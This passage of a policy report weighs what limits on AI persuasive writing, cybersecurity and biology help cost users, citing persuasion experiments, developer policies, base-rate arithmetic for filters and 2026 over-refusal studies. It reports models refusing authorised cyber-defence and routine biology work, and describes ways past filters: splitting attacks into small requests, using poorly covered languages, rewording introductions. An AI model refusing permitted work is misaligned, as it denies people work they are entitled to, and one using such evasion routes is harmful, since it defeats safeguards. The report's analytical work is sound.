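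The calculation assumes that the affected uses are as valuable as any others, which matters a great deal because a minority of users hold so much of the value. If a restriction instead halved the value of AI for 5% of users, about 5.8 million people at the March 2026 count, the loss would depend on who they were. They would lose $0.4 billion a year if they all valued AI at the median of about $11 a month, but at least $17 billion a year if they all belonged to the group that refused $500. Professional programmers are more likely than most to be in that group, since frequent use, use at work and technical help all predicted higher valuations. A restriction on coding could therefore cost more than its share of messages suggests.

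All of these figures leave out the profits of AI companies and most of what employers gain from their staff's faster work, because the survey asked people what AI was worth to them. An employee who saves ten hours a month might still accept $20 to give up AI if her employer gets the benefit.

It also leaves out effects on third parties, who may benefit from better software or have to repair buggy software. In book publishing, new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but researchers estimated that the wider choice could eventually raise readers' consumer surplus by 25% to 50%. Scam victims are also third parties, and their losses should be weighed against these gains.

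The largest omission is probably users outside the United States. The survey counts about 115 million Americans who use any AI tool, while more than a billion people use ChatGPT alone. The American valuation can't be applied to users elsewhere, because the amount people would accept to give up AI depends partly on their income. A shopkeeper in Nairobi might give it up for far less than $124.50 and still depend on it more than the average American does. In a survey of its own users, Anthropic found that people in lower-income countries thought AI could do a share of their work about 10 percentage points larger than people in richer countries did. A total in dollars would give their losses less weight than those of richer users, even where they have fewer alternatives.

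## Whether harmful persuasion can be separated from ordinary persuasive writing

Restricting persuasive writing would take little away from users if a developer could block only the harmful requests. Many forms of harmful persuasion exist, and some are easier to recognise than a scam email that matches a marketing email word for word. Supporters of separate instruments are right that a developer can't tell those two emails apart, but they assume the same about harmful requests in general.

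### What people write to persuade

A developer can't identify harmful persuasion by its techniques, because ordinary persuasive writing uses the same ones. Job applicants, lawyers, charities, health departments, shops and political candidates all choose the facts that help their case, and many appeal to fear, pity or pride. A fraudulent charity appeal may describe the same hungry child in the same words as a genuine one.

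False claims, a false identity, a vulnerable target and mass automation are other, better signs of harm. Honest writing sometimes shares these features, since a novelist writes in other people's voices and a charity may email a million supporters. The larger difficulty is that a request doesn't always show whether they are present.

| Feature | A request that reveals it | A request that hides it |
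| --- | --- | --- |
| False claim | An article saying that a vaccine contains microchips | A reminder about a debt that doesn't exist |
| False identity | Fifty reviews by invented customers | A letter from a user who falsely says he is the finance director |
| Vulnerable target | A message that plays on a neighbour's insecurities | A general sales letter that the user later sends to people with dementia |
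| Mass automation | Thousands of variations of one message | A single template that other software copies and sends |

Models can recognise many public falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently promoted. The chatbots did well, though the AI summaries in some search engines were less reliable. But in a Forum AI study of four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A model that erred this often when checking users' claims would block some true ones and let false ones through.

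Some users reveal the harm in their requests. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, which helped OpenAI see how large the effort was. A more careful propagandist could have asked for one critical post at a time, and each request would have looked like ordinary political opinion.

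### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

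A typical conversation moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

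The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made. They used a model with web search and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The claims were 81% accurate, but most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main stage of training | +1.6 points | More accurate, if later training was the same |
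| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | 10 to 16 points fewer accurate claims in the most persuasive models |

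Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, deep canvassing and appeals to the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be persuasive. The amount of information the model gave mattered much more, and each additional factual claim was associated with a change of about 0.3 points.

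Hackenburg and colleagues think the models' errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason they persuaded people. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones did not make a model more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

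*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. Whether the model argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, it moved the other candidate's voters towards the one it supported. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the experiments.

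Instructing models to be truthful did not eliminate inaccuracies. In a commentary on the research quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because they have more information about some subjects than others.

Both studies may overstate the effect of AI on actual voters. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. The experiments also don't measure how many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would.

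### Using the same ability to correct false beliefs

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI could greatly reduce belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers repeated the experiment with 2,193 American adults to find out why it works. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model summarised the theory in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which an AI argued against it.

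In the first study, average confidence fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then varied the conversation to see which parts of it mattered. Confidence still fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.6 when the AI had instructions to inform people and not to persuade them. Shorter replies and a debate format worked about as well as the original. But when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. (The study was too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points between versions, so the others may not be exactly equal.)

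The second study used a newer model, and participants' confidence in their theory fell by 14.6 points. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who had talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Of those who initially thought their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking the opposite. A single written message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a conversation.

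This is good evidence that the effect is real, but the original team ran the new experiments and measured belief immediately after the conversation. Rand also worked on both political studies, so confirmation from independent researchers would be valuable.

Together, the experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by quickly finding facts that bear on what a person already thinks. A health department answering a parent's worries about a vaccine needs this ability, and so does an anti-vaccine campaign trying to create those worries. Training a model to argue less well would weaken both. In the conspiracy experiment, taking away evidence and reasoning removed about two-thirds of the benefit.

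Restricting conversations but not written messages wouldn't separate harmful persuasion from ordinary persuasion either. In the political experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect. Single messages would therefore still be most of the way as persuasive as conversations, whether they were used to correct beliefs or to manipulate them.

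A limit on the leading models might also fail to stop the people it targets. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose its replies. A propagandist with modest resources could do the same, while a health department that relied on a commercial chatbot would have to use the weaker version.

Limiting a model's false claims is more promising than limiting how persuasively it can write. If false claims add little to persuasion, honest campaigners lose almost nothing when a model refuses to make them. But a propagandist can still mislead people by selecting true facts. The finding that lies are no more persuasive than truth probably doesn't apply to scams, because a scam usually depends on a specific lie, such as that the reader's bank account is in danger. The model usually can't check whether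 such a claim is true.

### Rules on political campaigning

Developers have tried both broad and narrow limits on political persuasion. An earlier usage policy from Anthropic prohibited using its products to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position" or to lobby officials. Read literally, this would bar a resident from getting help with a letter asking her council to build a pedestrian crossing.

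Anthropic gave up the broad ban in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the ban limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibit deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. This is one of the few cases in which a developer restricted a whole category of persuasive writing and then lifted the restriction because it hindered legitimate users. Anthropic didn't publish how many requests the old rule affected, so the amount of legitimate work it hindered is unknown.

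OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits the targeting and scale of persuasion. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it shouldn't write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxieties to stir up young British adults against their government. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it should give him general arguments and relevant information, but not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

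The rule against tailoring takes little persuasive power away from honest users, since personalisation added only 0.4 points in the experiments. For the same reason, it probably prevents little political manipulation. A rule against tailoring may do more against scams, where personal details can make a false identity believable, but this one covers only political views.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* sets further limits on what campaigns can do with its products. A campaign can get help with internal memos, research and a speech that a person will deliver. It can't use the products to write campaign emails, texts or social media posts for distribution, even if someone reviews them first. It also can't use them to run a chatbot that talks to voters, or to create fake endorsements or letters from invented voters. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give society more time to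 adapt to AI.

In 2023, Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that OpenAI had objected to how one company described a tool for sending huge numbers of targeted messages to officials, but not to the company's other product, which coached advocacy groups on improving their emails. OpenAI was also building a classifier to detect requests for large amounts of campaign text.

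A developer can sometimes remove the deceptive part of a request and still help. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now turns requested images of election interference into cartoons, so that people are less likely to mistake them for photographs. Satirists can still use the cartoons to make a point. No similar change of style would show readers that a written claim is invented.

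### How consistently models apply the rules

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of the company's own models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, some of which asked for campaign content. The requests were simple. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one mistake. Because Anthropic had already sorted the requests into harmful and legitimate, these results are a poor guide to requests that could be either.

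The models did worse when simulated users worked towards an influence operation over several turns. Opus responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet in 90%. Anthropic also tested whether models would run a whole operation on their own, and the models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. An agent running an entire campaign has to be told about the fake accounts and the intended audience, so it may have more evidence of harm than a chatbot asked for one post.

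The Washington Post got less consistent results from ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers when reporters asked in late July and early August 2026, but refused the same request about a month later. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a candidate, then refused an identical request the same day.

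The donation email is a hard case because OpenAI's rule depends on how the user will send it. A supporter might send it to her uncle, or a campaign might send it to 100,000 people. The request for texts aimed at mothers should have been easier because it named the target group. ChatGPT's failure suggests that enforcement can be inconsistent even when the relevant detail is in the request.

Enforcement has been a problem for years. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* described a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which OpenAI appeared not to enforce its ban on targeted messages. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation later produced personalised campaign advertisements with ChatGPT in about five minutes.

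Company policies have not kept AI out of political advertising. Slashdot quotes the Post's finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, two of them explicitly for advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle. The $187 million isn't limited to ads made with OpenAI's tools, so it doesn't show how often campaigns broke OpenAI's rules.

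### Free expression and private rules

Persuading other citizens is central to democratic politics, and limits on it can interfere with free expression even when they are meant to stop manipulation. A candidate who talks to farmers about crop prices and to students about rent is tailoring her message to each group, as politicians always have. Eric Wilson, a Republican consultant, told the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary, since a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a childcare policy but not to write a post promoting it.

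Inconsistent enforcement makes the objection stronger. If two rival candidates make the same request on the same day and only one gets help, that candidate gains an advantage by chance. Limits may also favour rich campaigns over first-time candidates who rely on a chatbot, because rich campaigns can hire writers or set up an open-weight model.

Defenders of restrictions usually reply that a private developer may set its own terms. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech restricts the government and doesn't require a company to write speeches for anyone. A user who dislikes one company's rules can choose another company or do the writing herself. Governments have less freedom to impose restrictions. More than 30 states limit political deepfakes, and opponents have challenged some of these laws as unconstitutional.

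This reply shows that a company is entitled to restrict political writing, but not that doing so would be wise. The reply is also weaker if every leading developer adopts the same ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to take the objection seriously. OpenAI is looking for ways to let its models engage with more political content, and Anthropic is working with three outside groups to review how its models treat free expression.

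### Which limits are cheap

Refusing openly deceptive requests does very little harm to honest users, who rarely need fake customer reviews, letters from invented voters or statements falsely attributed to officials. Novelists and people who train staff to spot fraud sometimes do, but a model can often help them by using obviously fictional names and organisations. Refusing to promote well-known public falsehoods also does very little harm, provided that the model checks them reliably and still lets users discuss them.

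Limits on mass automation disrupt more legitimate work, because charities, shops and campaigns all send messages in bulk. Account-level checks on high-volume senders would reduce that disruption. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messages is less selective because it covers honest campaigns as well as deceptive ones.

Of the options, making a model less persuasive harms legitimate writing the most, because it weakens job applications, legal arguments and corrections of false beliefs along with propaganda. Banning a whole subject, as Anthropic once did with political advocacy, also blocks a lot of honest writing.

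The limits that have little effect on legitimate users miss many scams, because a criminal can ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice without revealing any of the four features.

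## How many legitimate requests a filter would refuse

To catch scams that look like ordinary letters, a developer would need a classifier that checks all persuasive writing and blocks whatever seems risky. Even if the classifier were very accurate, most of the people it refused would be honest, because nearly everyone who asks for persuasive writing is honest.

### Why rare misuse defeats accurate filters

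Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Someone who heard that the filter allows 99% of legitimate requests would probably not guess that about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. The 1% false-positive rate applies to almost a million legitimate requests, while the 95% detection rate applies to only 100 malicious ones. If the developer reduces the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the filter wrongly refuses about 500 requests, or about five for each malicious request it catches. Catching every malicious request would help much less, because it would add only five catches and lower the ratio from 105 to 100.

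The ratio depends just as heavily on the base rate of misuse. The table assumes that the filter always catches 95% of malicious requests.

| Malicious share of requests | Legitimate refusals per catch, 1% false-positive rate | Legitimate refusals per catch, 0.05% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 5 |
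| 1 in 100,000 | 1,053 | 53 |

The number of honest users refused hardly changes from row to row, but the amount of misuse the filter stops does. The true share of persuasive writing requests that are malicious is unknown, and one in 10,000 is only an illustration. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that predict misbehaviour by AI models, uses 8% as the share of malicious queries and calculates that only 44% of flagged queries would be malicious. That result follows if the detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones.

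*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, turns the problem into a general rule. A filter's likelihood ratio is the share of malicious requests it catches divided by the share of legitimate requests it blocks. At least half of its flags are correct only if:

Likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

If one request in 100 is malicious, a filter must be 99 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a legitimate one for half of the requests it flags to be malicious. If one in 10,000 is malicious, it must be 9,999 times as likely. The filter with a 1% false-positive rate is 95 times as likely, and the one with a 0.05% rate is 1,900 times as likely, so both fall well short of 9,999. To reach that ratio, a filter that catches 95% of misuse could block no more than about one legitimate request in 10,500.

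A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it refuses are legitimate, because Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff also counts what each mistake costs. If a malicious request causes $500 of harm and a legitimate one is worth $1, as in the earlier illustration, each catch prevents $500 of harm at a cost of $105 in refused requests. But this assumes that a refused scammer gives up. If four out of five get their email from another model, each catch prevents only $100 of harm, and the filter does slightly more harm than good. Even then, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would clearly be worthwhile. A developer trying to prevent a pandemic could accept far more legitimate refusals per catch.

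### Catching more usually means refusing more

A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by making a filter less sensitive, but the filter then misses more misuse. In OR-Bench, a test of 32 models cited in *BioTIER* (2026), models that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. Anthropic reported that, on cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

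A better model can catch nearly as many malicious requests while refusing far fewer legitimate ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models biological sequences to screen, some of which came from toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, making it 2.2 times as likely to refuse a toxin as a harmless sequence. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, a ratio of 11.5. But if one request in 10,000 were malicious, a filter with that ratio would still refuse roughly 870 legitimate requests for each malicious one it caught.

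### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

Wrongful refusals are most common among people whose honest work resembles misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 exchanges with AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The requests all came from defenders at an authorised event, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The researchers tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They searched the answers for typical phrases and counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance that left out usable details.

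The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates were much higher for some of the most important tasks:

| Task | Requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| System hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Defenders can't easily avoid these words, because they have to describe an attack to stop it.

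Avoiding security keywords might not help much. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused. Given one refused request and one answered request, a program that used their overall meaning identified the refused one about 83% of the time. A program that used only the presence of security keywords or claims of authorisation managed 57%, barely better than guessing. The models seemed to refuse requests whose meaning was close to that of an attack, whatever words the student chose.

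The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of requests that contained both a security keyword and a claim of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely.

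A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated agent defending a network may fail at that step. The agent's instructions will also often include the kind of authorisation statement that made refusals more common in the study.

These rates are probably too high for current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test with 61 permitted security requests, such as examining the results of an authorised break-in test. The model, working as a coding agent, attempted each request ten times and helped 98.4% of the time. But Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers that check the public version's traffic, and these can block requests the model would have answered.

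### Refusals in biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on biology tasks and found that classifiers caused most of the refusals. Fourteen experts helped to write the two sets of tasks. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research but often contain alarming words. One asks for small proteins that would bind to a toxin in cobra venom, which is similar to work on antivenom. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and hide a hazard. One asks in ordinary terms how to produce the protein described in an attached file, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by examining the file.

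The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use files and tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the dangerous Red-Team tasks, so their likelihood ratios were below 1, and blocking tasks at random would have done better at singling out the dangerous ones.

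The design of the test exaggerates this failure. The researchers filled one set with suspicious vocabulary and removed it from the other, so the results don't show how often a filter refuses ordinary biology requests. Still, refusals depended heavily on how a task was worded. Combinations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that stricter safeguards refused more of both without getting better at telling them apart.

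In most combinations, the provider's filter blocked more tasks than the model itself refused. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. A filter that judges only the request can't detect a toxin in an attached file, but an agent can open the file. When asked to decide whether each task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13% when they were only given the task. They still missed most of the hazards, and filters blocked so many attempts that the sample was small.

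Wintermute and colleagues don't regard every Routine refusal as a mistake, since a public chatbot may reasonably be stricter than a service for verified scientists. The tasks measure how strict each developer has chosen to be. But strictness burdens the people who do this work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, on using AI for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

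### Why developers report much lower rates

Developers' own figures can be hundreds of times lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, it marked 0.05% for refusal. An earlier version had marked 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any malicious requests that the classifier correctly caught, so the share of legitimate requests it wrongly marked can't be much higher and may be lower.

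The classifier works in two stages. A check of the model's internal activity, which uses little compute, flags about 5.5% of requests, and a more accurate classifier then helps to decide which of those to refuse. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 get a second check and 500 are refused. The first stage can therefore wrongly flag many requests without affecting users.

The overall rate of wrongful refusals is also low because the topic is narrow and most people never ask about anything resembling a weapon. If 1% of requests concern related science and the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of those, it wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests. A chemist who asks about little else would still have one request in 20 refused.

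The share of legitimate requests refused also depends on the difficulty of the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder, specialised questions. In the same paper, larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. The models' own refusal rates vary just as widely. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that look harmful. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer set whose requests are harder to tell from misuse.

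Anthropic's system card reports how often its models refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of them on Claude's website and none through the developer API. Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% on the website and 0.59% through the API. These figures leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own refusals, not how often users have a request blocked. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology, notes that developers compete on such scores although their claims about scientific work rest on "no shared evidence base". This criticism applies more to comparisons between companies than to changes within one.

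The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been correct.

| Source | Requests | What it counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campbell and colleagues | Cyber defence competition | Refusals and vague answers by 2024 models | 12.2% |
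| Wintermute and colleagues | Legitimate biology with alarming words | Refusals by models and provider filters | 7% to 74% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Ordinary chat | Refusals by three models | 2.3% to 4.3% |
| Anthropic | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Refusals by Fable 5.1 without classifiers | 0% to 0.34% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Real requests to Claude | Blocks by a weapons classifier | 0.05% |

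Companies also use different units to count how often filters trigger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests and its errors are independent, a session of 50 requests has about a 2.5% chance of at least one wrongful block, so the filter's error rate is about 50 times higher when counted by session than by request.

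Finally, developers can define a mistake narrowly. Anthropic uses "false positives" for blocked requests that its classifier is not meant to block, so a count of them would leave out the harmless requests it acknowledges blocking deliberately as a safety margin. A developer can also change the refusal rate by changing its policy. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

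### Judging requests by their technical content

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), by Linder, Segal and colleagues at Irregular, proposes reducing wrongful refusals by looking more carefully at what a request would accomplish. It criticises policies that ban whole topics or rely on what users say about their intentions. In one example, a user asks a model to search a company's cloud storage for files with names that suggest passwords, download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical.

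Their framework rates the technical substance of a request on five properties:

- Offensive Action Contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- Offensive Risk: how much harm the attack could do, taking into account how far it could spread and whether people could reverse the damage.
- Technical Complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply.
- Defensive Benefit: how much the answer could improve a system's security.
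- Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users: how often defenders make such requests in their normal work.

The first two properties estimate the potential harm, and the last two estimate the value to defenders. Complexity affects both, because an expert answer can help either an unskilled attacker or a small company without a security team do something new.

Small changes to a request can change its rating. A model that checks private code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking the code for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing a program to exploit any flaws contributes much more. If the model also finds vulnerable targets and runs the program against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack. A ban on "hacking" might cover everything except the syntax check, whereas this framework lets a developer allow the check for security flaws and refuse the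 attack.

The framework also uses base rates. When defenders often make a type of request, a smaller share of the people making it are malicious, and refusing it does more damage. Suppose 100 in every million requests are malicious, 50 of those ask to steal passwords and erase the logs, and only 50 honest users ask for the same thing. A developer that refuses all such requests blocks one honest request for each malicious one, instead of 105. But it misses the other 50 malicious requests, which look like everyday work.

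Campbell and colleagues want models to consider a user's intent and authorisation, while Linder and colleagues would disregard what the user claims. Under the Irregular framework, a student who mentioned the competition would no longer be penalised for it, but she wouldn't get credit either. To get credit for real authorisation, she would need verified access.

Linder and colleagues let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and their ratings depend on expert judgement. They also acknowledge that an attacker can divide a task into requests that each contribute little. Testers hired by Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 in ten sessions. In four of them, the testers produced a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied or assembled the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results alone. A framework that rates requests one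 at a time therefore also needs checks on a user's wider activity.

### A filter for all persuasive writing or all code

At the same error rate, a filter refuses more legitimate requests when it covers a larger share of use. If the science relevant to weapons makes up 1% of requests, a weapons classifier that wrongly blocks 5% of them refuses 500 legitimate requests in a million. Writing made up 24% of ChatGPT messages in the study by OpenAI and David Deming, so a filter covering all writing with the same error rate would refuse about 12,000 messages in a million. Computing and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude's website, so a similar filter for code would disrupt about 17,500 conversations in a million.

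A filter's mistakes would probably be harder to avoid in writing than in weapons science. A second classifier helps only if it can find evidence that the first one missed, and a scammer's request for an invoice reminder may contain none. If half of all malicious requests are identical to honest ones, a filter that uses only the text can't catch more than half of the misuse without also refusing honest requests.

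Filters can miss harmful requests even when the harm is in the request itself. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested safety classifiers on 669,280 requests for text based on false claims. The newer ones flagged more than 30% to 50% in most cases, but one flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. A propagandist could write the request in a language that the classifier handles badly and translate the result. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, a filter that caught 40% of malicious requests and wrongly refused 1% of legitimate ones would refuse about 250 legitimate requests for each malicious one it caught.

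The Irregular framework would not justify a broad writing filter. By its criteria, a model should usually write an invoice reminder, because honest users often need one and it takes little skill to write, even though scammers would get reminders too.

A content-based filter can detect misuse more easily in code than in persuasive writing. A program that breaks into a server has functions that a spreadsheet macro lacks, so a developer can block some attack code without restricting most programming. But a filter can't identify fake login pages this way, because they are built like real ones.

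Coding agents also make small error rates more disruptive, because they may send dozens of requests to finish one task. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a session of 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. But errors cluster around certain subjects, so someone who maintains a company's login system might have a request blocked in most sessions, while someone writing a game might never have one blocked.

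## What limits on one widely used coding model cost in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with broader filters than it had put on any earlier model. Three days later, a government order led the company to withdraw Fable 5 from all users for 18 days. The model came back with a stricter cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic loosened over the following months.

These limits hurt users in three ways. The filters wrongly blocked some requests, an older model gave weaker answers in Fable 5's place, and nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 days.

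### What the filters blocked at launch

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations that defend important software. To make the model safe for everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

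This is easy to mistake for a false-positive rate. In comments SecurityWeek published, Varin Khera, a co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that SECStrike.ai's own tests had triggered far more blocks on legitimate security work.

Anthropic's figure measures sessions rather than legitimate requests, includes any attackers the classifiers caught, and averages over everyone who used the model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions involve security work, and 50 sessions fall back to Opus 4.8, including 15 of the security sessions. The overall fallback rate would be 5%, but the rate would be 75% for security sessions and less than 4% for the rest. So Khera's experience is compatible with Anthropic's figure.

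Many of the blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to catch more attacks, the company knowingly blocks some requests that are likely harmless, as a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage when someone gets around the classifier, because a small breach usually reaches only the harmless requests near the boundary. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

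Anthropic later published the four categories of cyber use that the classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
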